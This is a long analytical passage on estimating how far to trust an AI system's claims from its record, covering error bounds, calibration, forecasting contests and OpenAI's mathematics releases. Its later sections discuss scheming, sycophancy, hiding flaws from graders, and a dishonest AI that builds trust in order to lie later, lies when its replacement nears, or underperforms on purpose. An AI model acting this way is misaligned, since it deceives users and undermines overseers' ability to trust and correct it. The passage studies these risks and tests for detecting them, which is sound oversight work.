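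The starting assumption matters a good deal when the record is small. The system solved 3 of the 8 old mathematical problems in its record, for which Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 4/10, or 40 percent. A user who had expected about one in ten such answers to hold up might instead add one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures, which gives 4/18, or 22 percent. For all 1,000 claims, the same change lowers the estimate only from 94.9 to 94.2 percent.

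Statisticians usually give a range along with the estimate. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. If 950 of 1,000 checked claims were right, a standard method (Wilson's) gives 93.5 to 96.2 percent. For 20 out of 50 it gives 28 to 54 percent, and for 3 out of 8 it gives 14 to 69 percent. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many cases.

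This uncertainty also affects the estimate for the proof in claim (a). Combining the system's 40 percent record on hard problems with an assumed base rate of 1 in 100 for famous ones gave the proof a probability of about 6 percent. The same calculation gives about 3 percent if the true rate on hard problems is 28 percent, and about 10 percent if it is 54 percent.

A source that is sometimes wrong can easily get through a short test without a mistake, so a record without errors doesn't establish that the error rate is zero. If the source's true error rate is p, and its errors are independent, the chance that n claims in a row are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Under the rule of three, n claims without an error therefore give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. That limit is 6 percent after fifty claims and 0.3 percent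 after a thousand. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), because reports of new treatments often mentioned that no patient had suffered a complication when very few patients had been treated.

### Why testing cannot show very low error rates

Engineers ran into the limits of this arithmetic when software began to control aircraft. A function whose failure could bring down an airliner is usually required to fail less than once per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or more than three centuries for a thousand copies running side by side.

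Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that when nothing else is known about a program, a period without failures gives only about an even chance of another equally long period without failures. Laplace's rule gives the same result for claims. After n right answers in a row, the chance that the next n are all right is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), just over one half. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including experience with similar products and formal proof, and judged that it could not justify confidence in a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours either.

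The problem remains even if separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a disaster happens only if the versions fail together. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, objected that calculating the combined failure rate this way assumes the versions fail independently. Independence at such low failure rates is itself a claim about very rare events, and confirming it would take as much testing as the method was meant to save.

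Asking two AI systems the same question raises a similar difficulty. If each is wrong on 1 percent of claims, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 claim in 10,000. Confirming that joint errors are that rare would take about 30,000 questions without one. Systems trained on much the same text probably share some of their errors, so the real rate of joint errors is likely to be higher.

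Unlike aircraft, AI systems can produce test cases very quickly. Where a machine can check the answers, as with arithmetic, a developer could test millions of them. Rare claims with very high stakes can't be tested in such numbers, because there are few of them and each takes people a long time to check.

Acting on claim (c) would mean taking drastic action against an accepted practice. Suppose this would do 1,000 times as much harm if the claim is wrong as it would do good if the claim is right. Action is then worth the risk only if the chance of error is below about 1 in 1,000. To get an estimate that low under Laplace's rule, the system would need about 1,000 checked claims of this kind with no errors. To rule out a higher error rate with 95 percent confidence, it would need about 3,000. Nobody has a list of 3,000 equally grave moral conclusions with agreed answers, and even a flawless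 record on other matters can't show that the chance of error here is low enough.

### Accuracy, calibration and resolution

When a source states how confident it is in each claim, a record of checked claims shows its calibration and its resolution (how well it tells true claims from false ones) as well as its accuracy. A source can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose three systems judge the same ten statements, of which eight are true and two are false.

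| System | Probability given to each true statement | Probability given to each false statement | Statements on the right side of 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 8 of 10 | 0.32 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 10 of 10 | 0.32 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 8 of 10 | 0.40 |

On its scale from 0 to 2, the Brier score is twice the average squared gap between probability and outcome. System B is off by 0.4 every time, so its score is 2 × 0.4², or 0.32. System A is off by 0.2 on eight statements and by 0.8 on two, so its score is also 0.32.

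A and B have the same score, but B is much more useful. A is perfectly calibrated, since 80 percent of the statements it rated at 80 percent were true. But it gave the false statements the same rating, so its rating of any one statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. B is badly calibrated because it is far too cautious, yet it separated the true statements from the false ones without a mistake. Someone who had seen a longer record of B's ratings could learn to treat its 60 percent as near certainty. No such correction could make A's ratings distinguish true statements from false ones. C is right as often as A but scores worse because it is overconfident.

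The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score breaks down exactly into these parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty here depends only on the mix of true and false statements, and it is 0.32 for all three systems. A has no calibration error and no resolution. B has a calibration error of 0.32 and a resolution of 0.32, which cancel. C has a calibration error of 0.08 and no resolution.

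Calibration is hard to check at very high probabilities for the same reason that aircraft software is hard to test, which is that errors should be rare. A well-calibrated system that gives each of 100 claims a probability of 99 percent would get about one wrong, but zero or three wrong would also be unremarkable. For claims given 99.9 percent, it takes thousands of cases to tell whether the last decimal is justified.

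### Records in forecasting

Forecasting provides unusually clean records, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made and events later settle them. Until recently, those records showed people forecasting better than AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasting programs. The programs scored lower in every quarter from the third of 2024 to the second of 2025, and in three of the four the gap was too large to attribute to chance. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI systems could pass them by mid-2027.

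The Forecasting Research Institute operates another long-running comparison, ForecastBench. As Epoch AI describes it, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others automatically from databases of economic, financial and conflict statistics. It adjusts scores for question difficulty and puts them on a scale where 100 percent is perfect and 50 percent is an uninformed guess. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

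In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI. A p-value is the chance of seeing at least as large a gap if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, so none of these systems differed clearly from the superforecasters. This doesn't show that they are equally accurate, since a test can miss a real difference. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

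Good Judgment, the firm that sells superforecasters' services, disputed even this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all come from a single engagement in 2024, while the AI systems are still being improved and tested. The two sides therefore answered different questions, and their scores are comparable only because of the adjustment for difficulty. A forecaster quoted in the firm's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* added that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The firm has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are sound statistical objections. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would address the first objection.

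The overall score also depends on how the benchmark weights its two kinds of question. *The copier line*, an analysis of the published scoring code, found that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together count as much as their 521 database questions. Half of the human score therefore comes from a fairly small sample.

People and AI systems answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the tournament for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Metaculus, which doesn't build the competing systems, decides how each question resolves.

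A single tournament is still a noisy measure of skill. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a simulation in which a forecaster with a good deal of random error beat a perfect forecaster in 24 percent of 50-question contests. When a tournament has hundreds of entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as skilful. Three AI systems finishing in the top five is harder to explain by luck than a single win, though systems that rely on similar language models may get lucky together. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI company that competes in these tournaments, calls the recent wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

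These results are a good reason not to dismiss the system's forecast in claim (b) that a large bank will fail within two years. But they are averages over many ordinary questions, and large banks seldom fail. A depositor would learn more from the system's earlier forecasts of bank failures, particularly from how often it predicted one that didn't happen, though it may have made very few such forecasts.

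### Records on factual questions

Short factual questions should be the easiest to score, but the result depends on how one counts the questions a system leaves unanswered. OpenAI's post *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short questions with one correct answer each. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and left 1 percent unanswered. The newer model, a small version of GPT-5, answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and left 52 percent unanswered.

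The older model answered a slightly larger share of questions correctly. But a user who has just received an answer wants to know how often answers are wrong. The older model was wrong on 76 percent of the questions it answered, and the newer one on 54 percent. Those figures are high because the test's makers chose questions that language models found difficult, so everyday error rates should be much lower. OpenAI also graded its own models, and newer ones have since replaced both. The results are therefore more useful for learning how to read such a test than for estimating how often current systems are wrong.

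### Successes without the failures

In the SimpleQA comparison, readers could at least see all the questions, but many records list a source's successes and omit its failures. Without the number of attempts, we can't calculate the success rate, even if every listed success is real. Hindustan Times mentions a developer at Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Because the developer's account was chosen for doing so well, we can't use it to judge how Preseen's forecasts perform on average.

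In mathematics, the share of attempted problems that a system solves correctly measures its ability, while the share of its claimed proofs that are correct measures how far to believe it when it claims one. A system that solves only 3 percent of the problems it tries, and reports no solution for the rest, is still right every time it claims a proof.

Even the count of successes can be wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed,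 and Weil deleted his post. All ten results were successful literature searches rather than new mathematics.

Much more substantial claims followed in August 2026, when OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's staff helped formalize the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The company put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems. A computer check can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new, and experts told Scientific American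 that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026), published on 1 September 2026, provides a proper denominator, the number of problems attempted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave five models the same 68 open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that Bloom picked them from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if a program separate from the model accepted it as a valid Lean proof of exactly the stated problem, or of its negation.

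GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days later, solved 2 of the 68. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. So few successes are weak evidence of how the models rank. For problems of this kind, 2 out of 68 is compatible with a success rate from about 1 to 10 percent, and by the rule of three, 0 out of 68 is compatible with a rate of up to 4.4 percent. The run also doesn't measure how often these models announce a false proof, since the checker rejected any invalid proof.

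Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up, and reported them separately. Astra solved five of the problems at least once, including the first two. Individual solutions cost between $47 and $1,384. If Epoch AI had published only those five, Astra would have appeared to settle significant open problems for less than $1,400 each. But Epoch AI also reported that 172 attempts at most of the other problems all failed, and that the whole effort cost over $220,000.

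The fixed budget can also make the success rate look too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release earlier that month. The rate of two out of 68 describes one model's results in one attempt under set conditions, and a laboratory with a newer model and more money can do better.

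### The 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, is the largest record of AI mathematics so far. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. If each family stands for one problem, the published results cover about 9 percent of the problems attempted. The share solved could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out minor solutions, or lower, if some of the published proofs are wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

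How often the published proofs are correct is a separate question, and answering it requires dividing them by how they were checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. For the rest, readers had to rely on whatever checking OpenAI had done. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

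OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that all three came from a group of papers without Lean proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others to repair proofs or correct statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the errors, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the one behind the withdrawals.

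Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 percent, but this counts only mistakes found within one day, in papers that specialists may need months to read, so it isn't the error rate. The three withdrawals also aren't independent, because a single wrong sign caused all of them. The formulas earlier in this section assume independent draws, so they would count one mistake repeated in three papers as three pieces of evidence.

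The machine-checked results are far more secure, though a Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. A record of checked claims would therefore have to list the code as probably right and the paper as still unchecked.

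A fair record has to include claims that stay undecided for a long time, because leaving them out until they are settled would bias it toward claims that are easy to check. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory central to particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. The committee released the material in November, and *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, rejects the claim some had made that the material solves half of the problem.

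Independent grading of set problems avoids several of these faults. The organisers of First Proof, a test of AI systems on research-level mathematics, collected problems from mathematicians in many fields for its second round. According to Scientific American, they then paid experts to spend two days together at Harvard grading the answers. The organisers chose the problems, so a developer couldn't present only its successes, and the graders weren't judging their own product. However, the cost of expert time limits such tests to a few problems, which leaves wide uncertainty intervals.

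If the proof in claim (a) comes only as prose, without a Lean version, no published figure gives the chance that it is right. Sutherland expects most of OpenAI's manuscripts to prove correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, but that is a specialist's judgment rather than a measured rate. A modest study could estimate the rate of serious errors. If experts checked 60 randomly drawn manuscripts without Lean proofs, each from a different family, and found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the rate for such manuscripts at no more than about 5 percent.

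## When a good record does not carry over to a new claim

Sixty manuscripts without a serious error would be good evidence about the rest of that release, but much weaker evidence about the same model's judgment of banks or moral questions. Checking more manuscripts wouldn't change that. The model may be less able in the next claim's subject. Its training may have rewarded answers that please people, whether or not they are right. Or it may have been truthful so far only because it had more to gain by keeping people's trust for later.

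### When the subject changes

Deference means adopting a source's conclusion because the source holds it, without judging the reasons oneself. In 2026, people who work on AI risk argued over whether to defer to superforecasters about it. The critics thought that superforecasters' opinions should hardly change anyone's mind, because none of the usual grounds for deference applied. They listed four:

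- The source has a visibly good record in exactly the subject at hand. People with good judgment in their own field often hold strange views outside it.
- The source comes from a group that selects strongly for correct beliefs. Mathematicians qualify on mathematics and engineers on how cars work, because other people can check what they say. This ground is weaker for psychologists and weaker still for philosophers.
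- The source regularly makes sound arguments that change the listener's mind, and very few bad ones. The listener can then accept a conclusion even when the argument for it is too long to follow.
- The source is much more intelligent than the listener and is probably honest. Even this has exceptions, since many of the most intelligent people of a few centuries ago were superstitious.

The critics argued that superforecasters had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, and that superforecasters are much less strongly selected than mathematicians. They also found the arguments they had heard from superforecasters unpersuasive, such as the low base rate of extinction from new technology.

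Others defended some deference. Forecasting the effects of AI requires knowledge of regulation, technical progress and how quickly firms adopt new technology, and nobody has a checked record in all three. Experts are less reliable on subjects that provide little feedback, but so are listeners who rely on their own views instead. The defenders accepted that several AI specialists had beaten the superforecasters at predicting benchmark scores, but replied that someone who does this well may not be good at predicting catastrophes. They also objected that the critics were partly using their own opinions to dismiss other people's, since the critics decided which arguments were sound.

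In reply to the last objection, the critics fairly argued that nobody can defer to a source for its good arguments without first judging some of them. The objection about test scores is harder for them to answer, because it follows from their own demand for a record in exactly the subject at hand.

The same grounds apply unevenly to the AI system's four claims. For the proof in claim (a), the system has a small record in the right subject. Its developer can also train it on proofs that a computer has checked, which resembles the selection that makes mathematicians trustworthy. For the bank forecast in claim (b), most of the record concerns other kinds of question. For the moral conclusion in claim (c), there is no agreed record and no process that reliably removes mistakes, so the user has only the system's intelligence and their own judgment of its simpler moral arguments to go on. Intelligence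 supports deference only if the system is honest, and the only evidence for that in claim (d) is the system's own word.

A user who doubts that an ability carries over can express that doubt as a probability. Suppose that in familiar subjects the system endorses 95 percent of true statements and 5 percent of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 19. Suppose also that in a new subject, either this ability carries over in full or the system endorses half of all statements, true or not. The table shows how the system's endorsement changes the probability of a claim from a class where 1 in 100 is true.

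| Chance that the ability carries over | Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | Probability of the claim after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 16% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 9% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3% |

A 10 percent doubt about whether the system's record is relevant halves the likelihood ratio, because it nearly doubles the expected rate at which the system endorses false statements, from 5 to 9.5 percent, and barely changes the rate for true ones. The better a source's record, the more a small doubt about its relevance reduces the weight of its endorsement.

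### Choosing the system that does best on checkable questions

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI, has proposed a way to make more use of records in checkable subjects. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes the proposal in *Can AI do philosophy?* Developers would build several superintelligent systems, each with its own rules of reasoning, or "epistemic constitution". The systems might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, how they trade simplicity against fit with the data, whether they prefer intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and how they generalise from observable matters to unobservable ones. The developers would compare the systems on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the uncheckable questions to whichever did best.

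This applies the outside view to methods of reasoning instead of to single claims. A method that does well where people can check it seems the best one to use where they can't. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people already claim to know things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the observable universe. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published the post, replied that this confidence comes from a physical model supported by a great deal of evidence. On that reading, the example shows that evidence can support conclusions people can't verify directly, but not that reasoning is reliable without evidence.

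Ethics may also depend on having the right starting intuitions. Someone who reasons carefully from mistaken intuitions may end up with moral beliefs that are consistent but wrong. Suppose two systems reason equally well, but one starts from the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and the other from the view that some acts are wrong however much good they do. Both find the same proofs and make the same forecasts, so they score the same on every checkable question. They may still disagree about claim (c), and no number of further checkable questions would show which to believe.

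Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan might fail for this reason, but argues that a superintelligent system might start with better intuitions than ours. Human intuitions often go wrong because of known biases, such as failing to grasp the scale of very large problems, and such a system would presumably lack those biases. Developers could also combine the views of several high-scoring systems to reduce the harm from any one system's peculiarities. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60 percent that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions.

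The reply works for biases that also cause mistakes in checkable subjects. Someone who can't grasp scale will make bad forecasts about epidemics as well as bad moral judgments about them, and testing the forecasts would reveal the bias. But the reply doesn't help with intuitions that affect no checkable answer, and the two imagined systems differ in intuitions of this kind.

Another commenter at Forethought argued that we don't have to rely on extrapolation alone, because we can adjust for any differences we can identify between philosophy and the checkable subjects. Someone replied suggesting that we also test the systems on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. The commenter thought this was better but still incomplete, because people can also consider whether a system's basic rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves.

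Tests on cases where the testers are confident of the answer could tell the two imagined systems apart if their principles lead to different verdicts there. But claim (c) is that a practice most people accept is wrong. If the testers are confident that the practice is acceptable, they will mark down a system that condemns it, whether or not the system is right. For example, many panels in 1700 would have marked down a system for condemning slavery.

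Part of the difficulty is that philosophers often take a concept that people apply easily to familiar cases and work out how it applies to unfamiliar ones. For instance, most people agree that doctors may not experiment on a patient without consent. Whether it is also wrong to use pigs in medical experiments depends on how one extends the ideas behind that judgment. When judgments about cases conflict with general principles, philosophers revise either one until the two fit together.

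Two people can start from the same familiar cases, reason without mistakes and still extend a concept to new cases differently. Perhaps no fact makes one extension correct, and the only question is which one we would endorse after reflection. If so, being very good at mathematics is little help. A system might also know exactly how people would extend a concept and still extend it differently, so a test would have to cover what the system tends to do as well as what it can do.

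Long-range forecasts and moral claims are both hard to check. We can score a forecasting method on shorter-range or old forecasts, but we can't score moral reasoning the same way, because people disagree about which past moral judgments were right.

A mistake about what counts as manipulation could be much more serious than many philosophical mistakes, which do little harm and which people can correct later, because that concept governs how an AI system treats the person relying on it. A very capable system may find new ways of influencing people, and it would have to judge which of them count as manipulation. If it judged badly, the people it influenced might never notice.

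### What Redwood Research would require

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers deference on a much larger scale. AI systems would do nearly all the work of making later systems safe, and would also make the strategic decisions. The post suggests that a reasonable target is judgment about as good as that of top human experts, including in subjects with little or no feedback. The systems would also have to use that judgment to pursue what people actually wanted, and keep doing so through the equivalent of years or decades of work. They wouldn't have to be right about everything, because systems that were good enough at the start could improve their successors' judgment.

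Several of the tests in the post let people check work that is otherwise hard to check. A developer could remove the later results of a field that people have since worked out from a system's training data, then give the system one of the field's early, confused problems. A developer could also see whether a system reproduces or improves on unpublished conceptual work that some research organisations hold.

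Another test varies how closely people supervise the training. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a system, with graders who spend 1, 10 and 100 hours on each answer, then has experts spend 1,000 hours comparing the results. If the three versions score 60, 70 and 80 percent, quality depends heavily on supervision and will probably suffer on work that nobody can supervise. If all three score about 90 percent, that is some reason to expect the ability to carry over to such work.

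This is a better basis for trust than a single high score, because it measures how performance changes as checking becomes harder. But according to the post, its tests will probably provide useful guidance, not a high level of assurance. In philosophy, 1,000 hours of expert time may not produce an accurate answer, so even the final comparison might measure only agreement with the experts.

The post also assumes that somebody has separately ruled out scheming, in which a system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. It assumes the same of other problems that could make tests misleading, such as a system behaving differently because it notices the test. Redwood Research describes avoiding scheming as a large part of the whole difficulty. Its tests therefore address whether good work in one subject predicts good work in another when a system is not faking good behaviour.

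### Training that rewards approval

Training can lead a system to give misleading answers even if it isn't scheming. Developers improve a system by rewarding its better answers. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so developers can reward only valid proofs. Philosophy has no such checker, so developers could instead have professional philosophers grade the system's arguments, and reward the ones they grade highly. But this rewards whatever sounds right to philosophers, including arguments with flaws they miss.

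The grades may not even show whether the training has worked. Suppose a system produces 1,000 arguments, of which 200 are correct, and graders approve 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the flawed ones. They approve 480 arguments, a third of which are correct. After training, they approve 80 percent of all its arguments. At least two different changes could produce this approval rate, and the graders can't tell from the rate which one occurred. The system may still produce 200 correct arguments but hide flaws better, so that graders now approve 80 percent of the flawed arguments too and only a fifth of the approved arguments are correct. Or it may produce 400 correct arguments and also hide flaws better, in which case two fifths of the approved arguments are correct.

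In both cases, training lowers the likelihood ratio of approval from 2 to 1, so an argument's grade no longer helps to tell whether it is correct. The system needn't intend this. Even a system that fully shared its users' aims could convince them of a serious mistake about what they ought to do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI can already persuade better than skilled people, so users' own resistance may not protect them.

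Differences in training are a reason to doubt that the system's 95 percent record applies to claim (c). The system may have learned mathematics from checked proofs, where mistakes lowered its reward, but moral argument from graders, who could have rewarded a well-hidden mistake. A user who knows only the combined record can't tell how much of it comes from each kind of training.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about graders, because people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers would grade systems on how well they reason, not on whether the systems agree with them. Each generation of systems would then grade the next. If separately trained systems converged on an answer, that would be some evidence for it.

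A commenter on a Forethought post asked why anyone should believe that people can recognise good philosophy more easily than they can produce it. The post gives the example of the British philosopher Derek Parfit, and his work is easier to recognise as very good than to equal. But philosophers who agree about the quality of his work still disagree about his conclusions, so graders may be able to identify skill without being able to identify correct answers. Agreement between systems that learned from the same graders would not be independent evidence that an answer is correct.

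One possible remedy is to penalise a system during training whenever it persuades graders of something provably false. Ideally, it would become worse at arguing for mistakes than for truths. But developers could apply the penalty only to questions that someone can settle by proof. The remedy therefore depends on good behaviour carrying over to questions that nobody can settle, which was already in doubt.

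Some moral arguments contain a part that people can prove. In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any theory in a broad class of theories for comparing populations implies at least one counterintuitive conclusion. An AI system could look for more results like this, and people could check its proofs. Such a proof shows that certain principles can't all be true, but not which of them to give up. The system's advice on that choice is as hard to check as any other moral claim.

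Training on the approval of ordinary users can lead to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A record on neutral test questions may not reveal this, because examiners seldom say which answer they hope for. Suppose a system endorses 95 percent of true statements and 5 percent of false ones when the question is neutral, but 98 percent of true ones and 40 percent of false ones when the user has already said they believe the statement. The likelihood ratio of its endorsement falls from 19 in the neutral case to about 2.5 when the user has stated a belief.

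Developers can look for sycophancy by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion attached. To train against it, they can use consistency training, a Google DeepMind method that Clark (2025) describes in *Import AI 434*. The developer pairs prompts that should get the same answer and trains the model to give that answer to both. Clark thinks developers are more likely to adopt the method because it is simple. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer twice. But if the user's opinion no longer affects the answer, the model's record on neutral questions becomes relevant again.

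Sycophancy can also make an unwelcome claim more credible. A system that tends to tell users what they want to hear will seldom volunteer that their bank is about to fail, or that they are taking part in a grave wrong. If it does, sycophancy is an unlikely explanation, unless the user has shown a liking for alarming or radical conclusions.

### Sources that build trust in order to use it later

Checking enough claims in enough different settings will usually reveal sycophancy or a talent for persuasive mistakes. It is harder to detect a source that tells the truth for now because it plans to exploit people's trust later. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this problem: one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge only by its actions. The source becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. A source with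 bad motives has a reason to do the same, because it benefits from being trusted, and in some situations it then gains by deceiving the people who trust it.

According to the theory, even a purely selfish source has reason to be reliable while its reputation is worth more than anything it could gain by lying. This helps explain how people can work together for years without binding contracts. A long record of truthful answers can therefore support relying on a source for the same kind of routine matters, whatever its motives. The risk of a lie rises when lying would bring an unusually large gain, or when the source expects to lose its position soon anyway.

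Such a source can be patient. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 100 chance that a lie could gain it 1,000 units, and that on other days a lie would gain only 1. The first lie ends all trust. Each day there is also a 1 in 100 chance that someone replaces the source. The large opportunity and the replacement are equally likely to come first, so waiting is worth about 500 units, and the source tells the truth every ordinary day rather than lie for 1. If it learned that its replacement would arrive tomorrow, it would have no reason to pass up the 1 unit today.

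In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied this decision for governments with double agents, cracked codes or new weapons. Using such a resource risks revealing it, so a government must choose between using it now and saving it for something more important. During the Second World War, British intelligence had double agents send the Germans much accurate information. In 1944 it used them to help convince the German command that the Normandy landings were a diversion from a larger attack elsewhere.

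Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in models of this kind, a period of building trust typically comes before the exploitation that destroys it. In their own model, a spy with secret information avoids using it for a while to appear ignorant, so that the target acts more openly. So a poor record could also be strategic, if a system gained when people underestimated its abilities.

How much a clean record shows about honesty depends on how a dishonest source would have behaved. Suppose a user starts out 90 percent confident that a system is honest, then checks 300 of its claims on unimportant matters and finds them all true. If honest and dishonest systems would both always tell the truth on such matters, each true claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the user should still be 90 percent confident.

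Now suppose that a dishonest system also lies on 1 percent of unimportant matters. The chance that it gets through 300 claims without lying is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The odds of honesty rise from 9 to 1 to about 184 to 1, and the user should be about 99.5 percent confident that the system is honest.

| How often a dishonest system lies on unimportant matters | Confidence in honesty after 300 true claims | After 3,000 true claims |
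|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1% of the time | 92.4% | 99.5% |
| 1% of the time | 99.5% | Over 99.99% |

Most of the difference comes from an assumption about the dishonest system, and the 300 claims can't confirm that assumption. Innocent mistakes barely change the result if honest and dishonest systems make them equally often.

The remaining doubt about the system's honesty limits how much its word can count as evidence. Suppose it makes an important claim from a class where 1 in 100 is true, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is dishonest and wants people to believe the claim whether or not it is true. In the best case, an honest system would make the claim exactly when it was true. The claim is then certain to appear if it is true and has a 10 percent chance of appearing if it is false. That gives a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability that the claim is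 true from 1 percent to only about 9 percent.

If the user is 99.5 percent confident that the system is honest, the same calculation gives the claim a probability of about 65 percent. The claim reaches 95 percent only if the chance of dishonesty is no more than about 1 in 1,900. More skill or intelligence can't raise these probabilities, since the calculation already assumes that an honest system is never wrong. They do rise if a dishonest system would be unlikely to choose this particular lie. For the user who is 90 percent confident, if a dishonest system would choose this lie only one time in ten, the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 100, and the user should give the claim a probability of about 50 percent.

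There is some reason to expect a dishonest AI system to slip. *Dynamic Deception* (2016), an economics paper, analyses a party with private information whose opponents can observe its actions only imperfectly. The party is tempted to exploit its advantage bit by bit, which gradually reveals what it knows. A dishonest AI system might likewise take small gains when it thought nobody would notice, and a careful check of its old claims could then expose it. But if the system knows people check every claim, it has good reason never to slip. Open and thorough checking therefore keeps a system truthful on routine matters, but it also makes a clean record weaker evidence of honest motives.

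Unlike the German command, AI developers can copy a system, put the copies into staged situations where a lie would seem to bring a large gain, and see what they do. Redwood Research includes such sting operations among its tests and suggests that developers might even build an entire fake world. These tests let people check how a system behaves when the stakes are high, provided that it takes the situation to be real.

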